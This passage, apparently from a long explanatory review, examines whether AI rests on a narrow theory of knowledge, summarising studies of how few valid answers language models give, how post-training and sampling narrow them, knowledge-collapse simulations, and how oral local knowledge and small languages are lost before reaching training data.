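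Lewis and colleagues trace AI's blind spots to "certain Western rationalist epistemologies". They mention Descartes's separation of mind from body, religious beliefs that rank the afterlife above the present, and the habit of reducing experience to computation. But Western thinkers have attacked all of these ideas. Agre took his criticisms of AI from Martin Heidegger, a German philosopher, and Harold Garfinkel, an American sociologist, and Haraway and Harding are American academics.

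AI's intellectual ancestry is also mixed. Agre describes the founders of the field as rebels against behaviourism, the school of psychology that refused to talk about the mind. They claimed Descartes as a forerunner mainly because he felt free to describe elaborate rules of thought without saying what mechanism carried them out, and much less because he believed in a separate, non-physical mind. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, are closer to the behaviourists, because they guide their agents with rewards, as trainers do with animals. In *Future Imaginaries of Abundant Intelligences*, Lewis attributes "selfish utilitarianism" to the knower that AI assumes, but the phrase joins two opposed ideas, since utilitarians hold that everybody's welfare counts equally.

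Agre's experience suggests the best reply. He learned from the French historian Michel Foucault to ask whether two opposing schools of thought belong to a single way of thinking. Behaviourists and the founders of AI disagreed about nearly everything, yet both studied one organism or one mind at a time. Lewis and colleagues object to this shared assumption. Their argument would be stronger if they named it directly and dropped the word "Western", because it would no longer depend on a doubtful history of ideas.

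Indigenous people also disagree with one another. Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018), in *Making Kin with the Machines*, insist that there is no single Indigenous epistemology. One of them, Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, describes asking a group of mostly Native friends at a dinner whether to accept AI systems into their circle of kinship. Most were against it, some vehemently, and one guest later explained that AI had already developed as an exploitative, capitalist technology. Keith Goulet, a keeper of Cree language and knowledge, told Pechawis that he would accept an AI as kin, with a proviso. Because there is no single Indigenous view on many questions, developers can't fix AI by adding one.

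### How communities check what they know

The premise that other tested ways of knowing exist is the easiest to support. Lewis and colleagues point out that Indigenous peoples, like scientists, observe, form hypotheses and test them, and that they also keep knowledge in stories, songs and dances, which help to pass it on accurately. Aboriginal Songlines in Australia, for instance, map territory by word of mouth, and travellers test a song's directions when they follow them.

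Other checks rely on people who are responsible for the result. Noelani Arista, who co-wrote *Making Kin with the Machines*, posted a word a day, along with songs, chants and proverbs, to a Facebook group to explain the Hawaiian concept of aloha. She asked readers to correct her mistranslations. Brown and colleagues describe a prototype app that recognises objects and names them in Hawaiian. Its designers followed the community's protocols for checking whether a translation is appropriate. Fluent speakers have to make that judgement because a word can be in the dictionary and still be the wrong one to use.

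If the argument implied that every claim is true for the people who hold it, it would defeat itself. AI engineers have their own community and standards, and by those standards their foundation is adequate. Lewis and colleagues can criticise that foundation only if some ways of knowing do better than others at something both sides can recognise.

Haraway saw this danger and rejected relativism, calling it the "perfect mirror twin" of the claim to see everything, because someone who treats all positions as equal is also pretending to stand nowhere. She warned against romanticising the views of less powerful people, whose accounts need critical examination like anyone else's. Harding distinguished two ideas that are both called "relativism". She accepted that people's beliefs vary with their history and circumstances, but rejected the idea that all beliefs are equally well supported.

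Harding returns to this charge in *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*. She openly describes her programme as a political project that should produce science for social justice movements. This raises a different worry, that politics will decide which findings are accepted. The programme can avoid this if political aims help choose what to study but findings are judged on the evidence.

In everyday cases, pluralism of this kind causes little trouble. If a farmer says that a corner of the field stays wet into April and a moisture sensor reads dry, either one of them is wrong or the farmer means something by "wet" that the sensor doesn't measure, and somebody can dig to check. European physicians bled their patients for some two thousand years, which shows that the age of a practice does not prove the theory behind it.

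Claims that nobody knows how to check are harder to assess. Lewis and colleagues quote the Blackfoot philosopher Leroy Little Bear, who says that animals, rocks and trees are "simultaneously broadcasting across the whole spectrum of sentience". If a people has looked after its land well for centuries while regarding the rocks as kin, that is good evidence for its methods, and perhaps for the habit of treating land as a relative, which may lead people to take better care of it. It is much weaker evidence that rocks are sentient. A reader who doubts that rocks are sentient can still accept the evidence for the methods, which is all the argument needs, so the premise stands.

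### Whether leaving them out makes systems incompetent

In *Abundant intelligences*, Lewis and colleagues write that AI's blind spots make its systems "incompetent, even dangerous" in dealing with the complexity of human societies, and they blame gaps in mainstream research for "brittle solutions". They support this mainly by citing studies of biased systems, including one that found human-like prejudices in word associations learned from text. Those studies show real harm, but a biased result can have an ordinary cause, such as too few examples from one group, which engineers could correct without changing their idea of knowledge. To show that a missing way of knowing was responsible, researchers would have to add it to a system and check whether the system failed less often. The paper sets out a research programme and contains no data of its own.

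In 2026, AI systems improved rapidly on unfamiliar programming languages and games, which counts against the broadest version of the claim. These gains disproved the prediction that goal-seeking systems would stay helpless outside familiar tasks. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the developers had first adopted a wider theory of knowledge.

Lewis and colleagues have a good answer to this. Those tasks had fixed rules and instant feedback, so they suited a goal-seeking system unusually well. In a village dispute about who has the right to tell a certain story, the rules are partly what people are disputing, nobody can start again after a bad attempt, and a clumsy remark may damage trust for years. High scores on grid games are very little evidence of how an AI system would cope with such a dispute. They also don't show that it would cope badly, let alone that the cause would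 be the lack of an Indigenous theory of knowledge.

"Incompetent" also covers two different complaints, one about a system's capability and one about its goal. One of the programme's teams, in Hawai'i, makes the second when it objects that existing farm software concentrates on extracting output and neglects the lasting relationship between people and soil. A tool could predict perfectly which treatment will give the largest harvest each year, and a farm that followed it could still exhaust its soil in twenty years. The tool would have done what its designers wanted, but the goal would have been wrong, and a more capable tool would have exhausted the soil sooner. Because this complaint isn't about capability, benchmark results can't settle it, and it isn't evidence that the software is brittle.

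Agre proposed a way to test the charge of incompetence. When a technical approach seems to rest on a mistaken view of people, the critic should work out what trouble the mistake ought to cause in practice, then look for it. If chatbots treat users as lone, self-interested individuals, they should give worse advice to a family that decides things together than to one person with a similar problem, and the gap should be wider than it is for a competent human adviser. Lewis and colleagues make no prediction this specific. Agre added that if the trouble doesn't appear, the critic should ask whether something has hidden it. That is reasonable up to a point, but a critic who always concluded that the trouble was hidden could never turn out to be wrong.

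Agre's colleagues told him that if his ideas were any good, he should write a program that solved problems better than theirs. He thought this was unfair because criticism can be useful without a program, and because the existing approach had already defined what counted as a problem and a solution. He was right about criticism of goals and definitions, but a claim that systems are incompetent is about performance and needs some evidence of it. Lewis and colleagues are trying to build systems that would provide this evidence, though they admit that combining Indigenous knowledge with computing may be too difficult, or unsuited to changing AI in the way they hope. They have good reasons to call AI's usual foundation inadequate as a general account of intelligence, but they have not yet shown that it is why AI systems fail.

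## How few of the valid answers a model gives

It is hard to test whether a missing theory of knowledge makes AI systems fail, but one kind of narrowness is fairly easy to measure. Researchers can ask a model the same question many times and count how many of the valid answers it gives. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) used this method in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* to measure epistemic coverage, the share of all valid answers that a system gives. They call coverage narrow when the number of valid answers given falls below a threshold, which they don't fix because it depends on how many valid answers exist and on what the user wants.

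Coverage is the share of valid answers that a model gives. A model that answers "Einstein" all hundred times it is asked for a famous physicist is always accurate, but its coverage is low because it gives only one of many valid answers. Varied wording doesn't raise coverage, since a hundred differently worded essays on Einstein still count as one answer. Representing every social group doesn't guarantee high coverage either. Suppose farmers in three regions each know four ways to improve clay soil, with no overlap between regions. A chatbot that gives one method from each region represents the regions equally but covers only 3 of the 12 methods, or 25%.

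### Famous physicists and infinitely many primes

In their first experiment, Kirsten and colleagues asked ten models for well-known people in six professions. They requested six kinds of reply, such as a short article, a poem or just a name, and each model answered every request 100 times. The researchers compared the names with Wikipedia's lists for each profession. In 6,000 replies about physicists, the ten models together named 70 people, about 6% of the 1,077 on the list. Einstein came up most often, though Llama 4 wrote all 100 of its short articles about Stephen Hawking. For the other professions, the share of listed people named ranged from 2% for composers to 24% for women philosophers.

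These percentages depend heavily on the lists. Wikipedia's list includes many physicists few readers would call famous, so 1,077 probably overstates the number of good answers. The lists also omit some people, which would make the true coverage lower. But the models' repetition doesn't depend on any list. In ten replies to the same request, they averaged between 1.9 and 4 different valid names.

The second experiment used nine mathematical problems that have several known proofs. Each model wrote ten proofs for each problem, and GPT-5 sorted the proofs by method. When asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the models kept giving Euclid's proof. It takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. The result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so none of its prime factors are on the list.

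Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Ten replies could have included up to ten of them, but the models gave only Euclid's. One proof they left out, by Leonhard Euler, uses the fact that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which would be impossible if there were only finitely many primes. A student who sees only Euclid's proof misses this connection between primes and infinite sums, which later mathematicians used to study how primes are distributed. To prove Fermat's little theorem, Google's Gemini models used induction while OpenAI's models tended to use a more general theorem of Euler's, so the technique a student learns may depend on which company's chatbot they use.

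### Asking for someone else

Kirsten and colleagues also compared four ways of asking for people in the six professions. The table shows how many different valid names the models gave in ten replies to each of the 36 requests.

| Way of asking | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | All ten models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same request in ten new conversations | 41 | 34 | 227 |
| New conversations, with earlier names ruled out | 133 | 133 | 275 |
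| One conversation, asking each time for a different person | 124 | 151 | 511 |
| Ten answers requested at once | 96 | 90 | 345 |

Asking for a different person raised the average from 2.9 distinct names in ten replies to 8.2. Ruling out earlier names worked about as well for each model individually, but it pushed them towards the same second choices, so the total across all ten models rose only from 227 to 275.

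Weaker models soon ran out of valid answers. After 100 rounds of ruling out names, Gemini 3 Flash had given an average of 88 valid names per request. Qwen 2.5, a small model, had given 26, and 71% of the names it offered were invalid. For example, it suggested Aristotle as a woman philosopher. The stronger models could evidently name many more people than they did by default, but a user has to realise that other answers exist before asking for them.

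### Newer models, web search and local languages

Names are easy to count, but most answers make several claims at once. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of claims that 27 models made about 155 topics, from democracy to K-pop. They used 200 differently worded requests for each topic. Another language model split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims that meant the same thing. If pᵢ is the share of claims in group i, then

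diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The score is the number of equally common claims that would have the same variety as the model's answers. Four claims with a 25% share each give a score of 4. If one claim has an 85% share and the other three have 5% each, the score is 1.8, because the model gives the first claim most of the time.

Newer models gave more diverse answers than older ones in every family except Qwen, so the results count against the view that models' answers are steadily narrowing. GPT-5, the most varied system, had an average diversity score of 2,621. The top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, about 19% higher. This comparison reflects what many users see collectively, since one person rarely reads 40 web pages about a topic or sends a chatbot 200 versions of the same request.

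Giving a model retrieved web pages before it answered raised its variety score by about 657 points, from an average of 940. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and keep producing the same text. But the score counts false claims as well as true ones, so some of the smaller models' variety may come from mistakes.

Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about topics from eight countries with the English and local-language versions of Wikipedia. The claims reflected the English version more for five countries and the local version more for none. The researchers asked their questions in English, so this doesn't show what the models would tell someone asking in the local language. Retrieval did not eliminate the gap between countries. It helped most where the search results were varied, and American topics were among those that gained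 most, though the researchers ran their searches from the United States.

### Whether different models give the same answers

Switching from a repetitive chatbot to another one helps less than a user might hope, according to *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, and each model answered every request 50 times. A program then turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how alike two replies were, with 1 as the highest score.

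In the main comparison of 25 of the models, replies from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise phone cases. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, the replies seemed to form just two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

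Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Jiang and colleagues used replies to unrelated requests, which score about 0.1, as a reference point. But two short metaphors about time are similar even if one compares it to a river and the other to a thief. Pairs like these, with the same request but different ideas, typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues found 61% of pairs above 0.8, two to three times as many, so some real convergence remains.

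Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the metaphors for time. The river appeared in 81% of replies from 15 newer models. In the original replies they rechecked, 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving. One metaphor dominated and many others were rare. Time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. Asking for something less predictable cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

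Neither study established how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from online workers, but suspected that AI had written most of them. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a human habit. The evidence shows that models often agree, but without a reliable human comparison, it doesn't show how much narrower their answers are than those of the people they learned from.

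### Which answers disappear

A drop in variety does more harm if the lost answers are all of one kind. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) examined this in eight families of open models. It compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with post-trained models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and give answers people like. Each model answered 64 versions of a request for a promising solution to climate change, 50 times per version.

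The odds that a large post-trained model mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times those for a smaller base model. If the base model mentioned it in 10% of replies, the large model would mention it in 83%. Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy all became less common. Small, fast models from leading companies mentioned nuclear energy more often, but still rarely mentioned the social and economic approaches. In a second test, on poverty and homelessness, post-trained models favoured universal basic income and retraining workers over reforming landlords' practices.

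Part of this may be reasonable, since someone who asks for the "best" solution in one sentence is asking the model to choose, and renewable energy is a defensible choice. It is harder to justify a whole type of solution being almost absent from thousands of replies, particularly because users may not notice that it is missing.

### Where the narrowing happens

Some of the narrowing is already in the training data. People write far more about Einstein than about most other physicists. Suppose, with invented figures, that writers who need a famous physicist choose Einstein 60% of the time, Marie Curie 25%, Richard Feynman 10%, and one of fifty others the remaining 5%.

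Training a model to predict the next word doesn't by itself exaggerate these differences. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so a perfectly trained model would also output "Einstein" 60% of the time. But each of the fifty others has a share of only 0.1%, so the training text contains few examples of each, and getting their probabilities wrong hardly affects the loss.

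In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the loss of variety during the next stage, post-training. They studied Olmo 3, a small open model whose developers released copies from every stage. One version learned to reason from example answers written by just two other models, which removed 62% of the base model's variety. Another version, which used examples from more sources, lost 38% at that step and a further 23% in preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers that people or other models prefer. Both versions ended up with little more than a third of the original variety. Versions that skipped both steps and learned only from rewards kept 93% on average.

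Some of the lost variety came from mistakes, which were not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. Judges preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the post-trained models had become less varied in their stories.

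Preference training can turn a small difference in quality into a large difference in frequency. In a standard version, a reward model scores each answer, and the ideal result of training is

new share ∝ old share × e^(score/β)

Here β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. Suppose two answers have shares of 60% and 40% and scores of 1.0 and 0.8. With β = 0.1, the first answer's share rises to 92%, whereas equal scores would leave the shares unchanged. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models matched people's ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. A meaningless difference in score could therefore nearly eliminate a good answer.

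Post-training doesn't have to narrow a model's range of answers, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that further training on example answers can correct a model whose answers are too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

The last step is sampling, in which a program uses the model's probabilities to pick each word. A common setting limits the choice to the most likely words that together reach 90%. If each physicist's name counts as one word, Einstein and Curie reach 85% and Feynman brings the total to 95%, so the program never picks any of the fifty others. Einstein's share rises from 60% to 63%. But Kirsten and colleagues still got very few names without this cut-off. More random sampling hardly helped. It changed Gemini 3 Flash's style, but the model still wrote about the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. Most of the narrowing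 they measured must therefore have happened before sampling.

### From narrow answers to knowledge collapse

Narrow answers would do more damage if people came to rely on them and lost access to other knowledge. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulated how this might happen. Knowledge collapse is the progressive shrinking of the knowledge people can reach because they rely on systems that repeat the most common part of it.

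In the simulation, all there is to know forms a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare at the edges. Each person can pay full price to learn something from anywhere on the curve, or pay less for AI, which draws from the middle. Public knowledge is a curve estimated from the 100 most recent things people learned. People will pay more for rare knowledge if they think it is valuable, so collapse is not inevitable. But as more people choose AI, the public curve narrows, and those who come later may not realise what it leaves out.

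Peterson's model measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, for a perfect match, to 1. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 if AI offered no saving, 0.22 if it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 if it was half price. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not observations of a real society. One assumption is that AI keeps drawing from the middle of the distribution, whereas Wright and colleagues found that newer AI models are giving more varied answers.

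Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a different route. When people work something out for themselves, they add a little to what their community knows. If AI does the work instead, they may make less effort and the community learns less. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of this kind of argument, treats the risk as serious but argues that the outcome depends on how sharply people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured for the model.

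Retrieval can also stop helping if the retrieved pages come from AI. In simulations described in *RAG Collapse* (2026), the range of a model's answers collapsed when the documents it retrieved were its own earlier writing. Software that detects AI-written text would not fully solve this, because it could miss an article that a journalist wrote by hand using ChatGPT's list of the best films of all time.

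Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having several different models slows such a decline. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its own part and then generated new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text, then divided it among the copies for the next round of training. After each round, they tested how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

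The single model did best at first, because it had trained on all the data, but it got worse quickly. Over ten rounds, groups of four had the best average results. With a larger model, groups of sixteen did best. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round helped the single model most, but variety was still an advantage in the longer run.

A likely reason is that a model learns little from its own output, while text from a differently trained model may contain something it has lost. But the largest models in the experiment had only about 350 million parameters, and most or all of their later training text was machine-written, a much larger share than on today's web. How well a model predicts Wikipedia text is also an indirect measure of how many ideas survive. The experiment supports the idea that variety among models slows their decline, but it doesn't show how much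 variety would be needed to preserve human knowledge.

### When one answer is enough

Low coverage isn't always a fault. A nurse who asks for the standard dose of a drug needs only that dose. Euclid's proof is a good choice for a beginner because it is short and needs almost no background. Kirsten and colleagues accept that a standard answer is often appropriate, and that details from the user can rightly reduce the options. For example, a request for a book for a nine-year-old who likes whales has fewer good answers than a request for any good book.

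GPT-4o classified 500 short questions from real conversations and judged that about 75% had more than one valid answer. Many of the people who asked them probably still wanted only one. Variety matters more when someone is exploring a subject, comparing options or learning different methods, and when many people ask the same thing. If thirty pupils separately ask a chatbot for a famous physicist to present to their class, Einstein is a good answer for each of them, but if they all get that answer, the class will hear about only one physicist.

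## Experience that was never written down or digitised

A chatbot can name a different famous physicist when asked because the other names are in its training data, but further questions can't bring out an answer that nobody ever wrote down. Knowledge of how to manage the lakes of Bengaluru, in southern India, is an example. For centuries, communities such as the Neeruganti controlled the flow of water through a series of linked lakes and shared it fairly. They removed silt, cleared feeder channels, and advised farmers what to grow depending on the rains, often suggesting crops that needed less water. They passed this knowledge on by word of mouth in their own language, and very little of it is online.

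Deepak Varuvel Dennison, who studies the design of responsible AI at Cornell University, argues in Aeon's *Holes in the web* (2025) that chatbots have learned from only a small part of human knowledge, and that relying on them will make the rest harder to keep. He took his examples from India because he knows it best. They show how knowledge goes missing, but they are too few to show how much is gone.

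### From a lake to a chatbot's answer

The Neerugantis' advice on what to sow after weak early rains can appear in a chatbot's answer only if people keep using it and teach it to others. Bengaluru turned to distant dams and boreholes, and from the late 1960s the Green Revolution brought in crops that needed more water and fertiliser. Many Neerugantis left for other work. Dharan Ashok, an architect who revives natural building methods, told Dennison about a similar loss. He had hoped to learn how to make a type of limestone-based brick, but the last artisan who knew how died first.

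Someone also has to record what the elders say. Perumal Vivekanandan, founder of the Indian non-profit SEVA, has documented more than 8,600 local farming and livestock practices by travelling between villages. Even a careful note can leave out something essential. "Sow millet if the rains are poor" doesn't explain how an elder decides in June that the rains will be poor. Public records also cover some peoples far better than others. Hindi has roughly sixty times as many speakers as Czech, but *Wikidata*, a public database linked to Wikipedia, lists Hindi as a language of only 0.17% of the people it describes and Czech as a language of 7.4%, according to *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026).

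A notebook in an office drawer is no use to a model until someone types or scans it and puts it online. The people who know the most about their local land and water are often the least able to do this themselves. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not. The share online is 82% in cities and 63% in the countryside. In low-income countries it is 32%. A grandchild or a visiting researcher can publish on someone else's behalf, but what gets published depends on that person's interest and understanding.

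Next, a web crawler has to find the page. A crawler starts from a list of addresses and follows links, so it may never reach a scanned pamphlet that no other site links to. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes copies of billions of web pages, which many developers use for training. The program it uses to label each page's language can identify only 160 languages. A page in any other language may still be in the collection, but with the wrong label or none, so a developer looking for text in that language will probably miss it.

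Developers then remove pages that look like junk, such as duplicates, broken text and advertising. A transcript of an old man talking about silt, full of repetitions and half-finished sentences, could easily fail a filter designed for polished prose. The remaining text in a small language may also come from unrepresentative sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that in FineWeb-2, a public collection of web text in many languages, state media supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur and 6.8% of those in Khmer, compared with 0.2% in Chinese. The differences may partly reflect which sites the crawler reached and which pages the filters kept. Still, a model trained on this collection would learn a good deal of its Uyghur from state outlets.

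Even if the transcript survives all this, it is one document among billions, and a model can get it wrong with almost no effect on its overall loss. Later training on people's preferences is unlikely to help. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 conversations from Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, and found that 76.3% were in English. Only one was in Hindi, although Hindi speakers make up an estimated 4.8% of internet users and a representative sample would have had about 29. Few of the people rating answers on such a site could tell whether a reply about Bengaluru's lakes was right.

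Developers can also deliberately exclude local knowledge from a chatbot's answers. Dennison spoke to a senior leader at the organisation behind a chatbot that advises more than 8 million farmers in four countries in Asia and Africa. The chatbot draws mostly on material from governments and international development organisations, which tend to rely on published research. The leader acknowledged that it leaves out many local practices that might work, because the research literature doesn't document them. Research-based advice can also be wrong, but the organisation can defend having given it if a crop fails. Adding SEVA's records to the training data would not change that policy.

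### How modest losses multiply

The share of local knowledge that reaches an answer is the product of the shares that survive each step:

share in answers = taught × recorded × digitised × crawled × kept by filters × learned × given

Each factor is a fraction of what survived the previous step, so the losses compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of a community's practices that reach each of the seven steps survive it. About 8% (0.7⁷) would then reach an answer. If the survival rate for facts about a well-documented subject were 95% at each step, about 70% would reach an answer, more than eight times the share of the community's practices.

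Fixing one step leaves the losses from the other six. A crawler that found every page, for example, would raise the community's share only from 8% to 12%. If any step keeps nothing, improving the others doesn't help, as happened with the limestone brick when the last artisan died. Hindi has a lot of text online, so the later steps probably matter more for it.

### Languages people speak and languages on the web

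The 2026 edition of Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists 7,170 living ones. Ethnologue's *Welcome to the 27th edition* explains that the exact number is unknowable because both the languages and what researchers know about them keep changing. The linguist Claire Bowern told FBC News that 90% of people speak 10% of the languages. On that estimate, the remaining 830 million people speak about 6,450 languages, an average of fewer than 130,000 speakers each. About half of all languages are endangered.

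Even the largest languages have very unequal shares of the web. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists page shares from a March 2026 edition of Common Crawl alongside numbers of speakers. In the table, speaker numbers are given as shares of the world's 8.3 billion people. The Russian row comes from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), and the Hindi row, which dates from 2025, from Dennison's essay.

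| Language | Share of people who speak it | Share of Common Crawl pages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 18% | 41% |
| Chinese | 13% | 5.0% |
| Hindi | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Spanish | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 4.5% | 0.65% |
| French | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Russian | 3.1% | 6.5% |
| Indonesian | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| German | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| Japanese | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Tamil | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| Tagalog | 1.0% | 0.01% |

A later crawl, from July, was almost the same, with English at 40.6% and Arabic at 0.65%, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026).

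The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much of a language is online. Icelandic has 370,000 speakers and 0.038% of the pages, almost as many pages as Tamil, which has 85 million speakers. Icelandic therefore has nearly 180 times as many pages per speaker. The true difference is probably smaller, because the language detector tends to undercount languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

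Some of the gap may come from the crawler rather than the web. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that English accounts for 20% of all web pages, Chinese for 19% and Hindi for 3.8%. If so, Hindi's share of the web is about 19 times its share of Common Crawl. On the million most visited sites, however, it puts Hindi at 0.75%, which suggests that much Hindi text is on sites that get little traffic. Some of these figures are estimates, so although they indicate that the crawler misses a lot of Hindi, they can't show how much.

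A language's share of pages also differs from its speakers' share of recorded knowledge. Tagalog's share is tiny partly because people in the Philippines do much of their online writing in English. If a Filipino fisher blogs about monsoon winds in English, the blog counts as an English page, but a model can still learn from it. A model can't learn most of what the Neeruganti elders know this way, because nobody has published it in any language.

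### How well models handle small languages

Burkert and colleagues, who work for the language-services company RWS, tested 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026. Each model translated a set of English sentences into another language and back. Three other models, from three companies, then scored how much of the original meaning remained, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the harder half of the sentences, the 53 models averaged 0.88 for German and 0.87 for French, but only 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. In a typical failure, "she dismissed his concerns" came back as "the concerns were dismissed", which leaves out who dismissed the concerns and whose they were.

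Scores correlated closely (0.86) with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, falling by roughly 0.12 with each tenfold drop in share. German has about 60,000 times as many pages as Fijian, a gap of nearly five such drops. Maltese was an exception, scoring about 0.74 with only 0.003% of the pages. Burkert and colleagues suggest that its status as an official language of the European Union helped, because institutions produce carefully translated text in it. A modest amount of good material can apparently make up for a lot of missing web text.

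The gap is closing. Between the earliest and latest models in the test, the average score for the ten languages that the researchers classed as low-resource rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for the nine high-resource languages other than English rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reached about 0.74 on the low-resource languages. The speed of the change is uncertain because the high-resource languages had little room to improve and few of the models dated from before 2025. But a rise from 0.33 to 0.74 is still large, and it came before the stronger models of autumn 2026.

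Progress has been uneven among languages of similar size. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), an older model, Gemini 2.0, sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. It did much worse in Wolof and in Yoruba, which has about 50 million speakers. Sorting by topic is much easier than translating, since a model can often do it by recognising a few words.

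These tests leave out the languages that are likely to fare worst. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a settled written standard, so that linguists could agree on what was correct. This requirement excluded Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two alphabets, and would exclude any language that people speak but don't write.

Knowing a language is also different from knowing the place where people speak it. A model could translate a sentence about clearing silt into perfect Kannada, the main language around Bengaluru, without knowing when the Neerugantis cleared it or why. Dennison worked with Microsoft Research on several AI systems built for non-Western users and reports that they often overlooked local knowledge, but he gives no scores. Such knowledge is hard to test because an examiner needs an answer key, and questions taken from an encyclopedia or a government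 handbook would cover only facts already written down. To test what the Neerugantis know, researchers would have to write the questions with them. The evidence that models are catching up in small languages is therefore much stronger than any evidence that they are catching up on local knowledge.

### Rare words that models stop using

A language can have plenty of text online and still lose words. In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2025) argues that this may happen when models learn from text that other models wrote. The "tail" is the many words and grammatical forms that people rarely use. In earlier experiments, Vanmassenhove and colleagues found that the translation programs they tested usually translated the English word "president" into French as the masculine *président*, and too rarely as the feminine *présidente*. After being repeatedly trained on their own output, the programs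 stopped producing the feminine plural, *présidentes*, which French needs for a group of women presidents.

Chance alone can remove a rare form of a word. In an invented example, a form accounts for one in every 1,000 uses of a word, and a model reproduces this proportion perfectly. If the next model learns from 1,000 uses generated by the first, there is a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, chance that none contains the rare form. Once the form is missing, later models have no examples to learn it from. A form that accounts for 5% of uses would practically never vanish this way. If the first model also overproduces common forms and halves the rare one's share, the chance of losing it in a single round rises to 61%. New human writing can bring the form back if people still use it and their text gets into the training data.

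Small languages are more exposed because they have less human writing to dilute the machine-written text. A million machine-translated pages would be about 0.1% of all pages in a language with a billion human-written ones, but half of all pages in a language with a million. Vanmassenhove cites research showing that machine translation already produces a substantial portion of web text in many languages. The process may also replace local forms with English ones. In one study Vanmassenhove describes, models made up Irish words by giving English words an Irish spelling, although Irish speakers often do the same.

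Models can also fail to notice when a necessary form is missing. Fijian has one verb for eating, *kana*, and another, *kania*, for eating something in particular. Burkert and colleagues report that three of five models accepted a sentence that wrongly used *kana* for eating a fish. Linguists wrote the test sentences specifically to fool models, so this doesn't show how often models make such mistakes. Models that did badly on these sentences did much better on more ordinary errors.

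Vanmassenhove's paper is a position paper based on other studies, and its main experimental example comes from older translation programs trained under artificial conditions. Languages also lose words without machines. "X-ray" replaced "Roentgenogram", for instance, with little harm. One study of digitised books estimated that English gained about 8,500 words a year over half a century. Vanmassenhove accepts that some researchers would regard more uniform language as more efficient. Whether models can change how people write depends partly on how much people borrow from them. There is some evidence that people do, since words such as "delve" suddenly became more common in the summaries of medical papers after AI writing tools became available to the public.

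This matters for local knowledge because it is often expressed in rare words. An environmentalist friend of Dennison's observed that people who live closely with their surroundings have more detailed names for the plants there. If a model replaces three local names with one general word for "grass", a reader can no longer tell which plant a piece of advice was about.

### Whether chatbots will widen the gap

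Dennison worries most about how people use chatbots. He cites a large study in which around half of the requests to ChatGPT were for practical guidance or information. If people take questions to a chatbot that they would once have taken to an elder, the elder has less reason to maintain the knowledge and fewer people to pass it on to. The loss would then begin at the first step of the path as well as the last, which is one way knowledge collapse could start.

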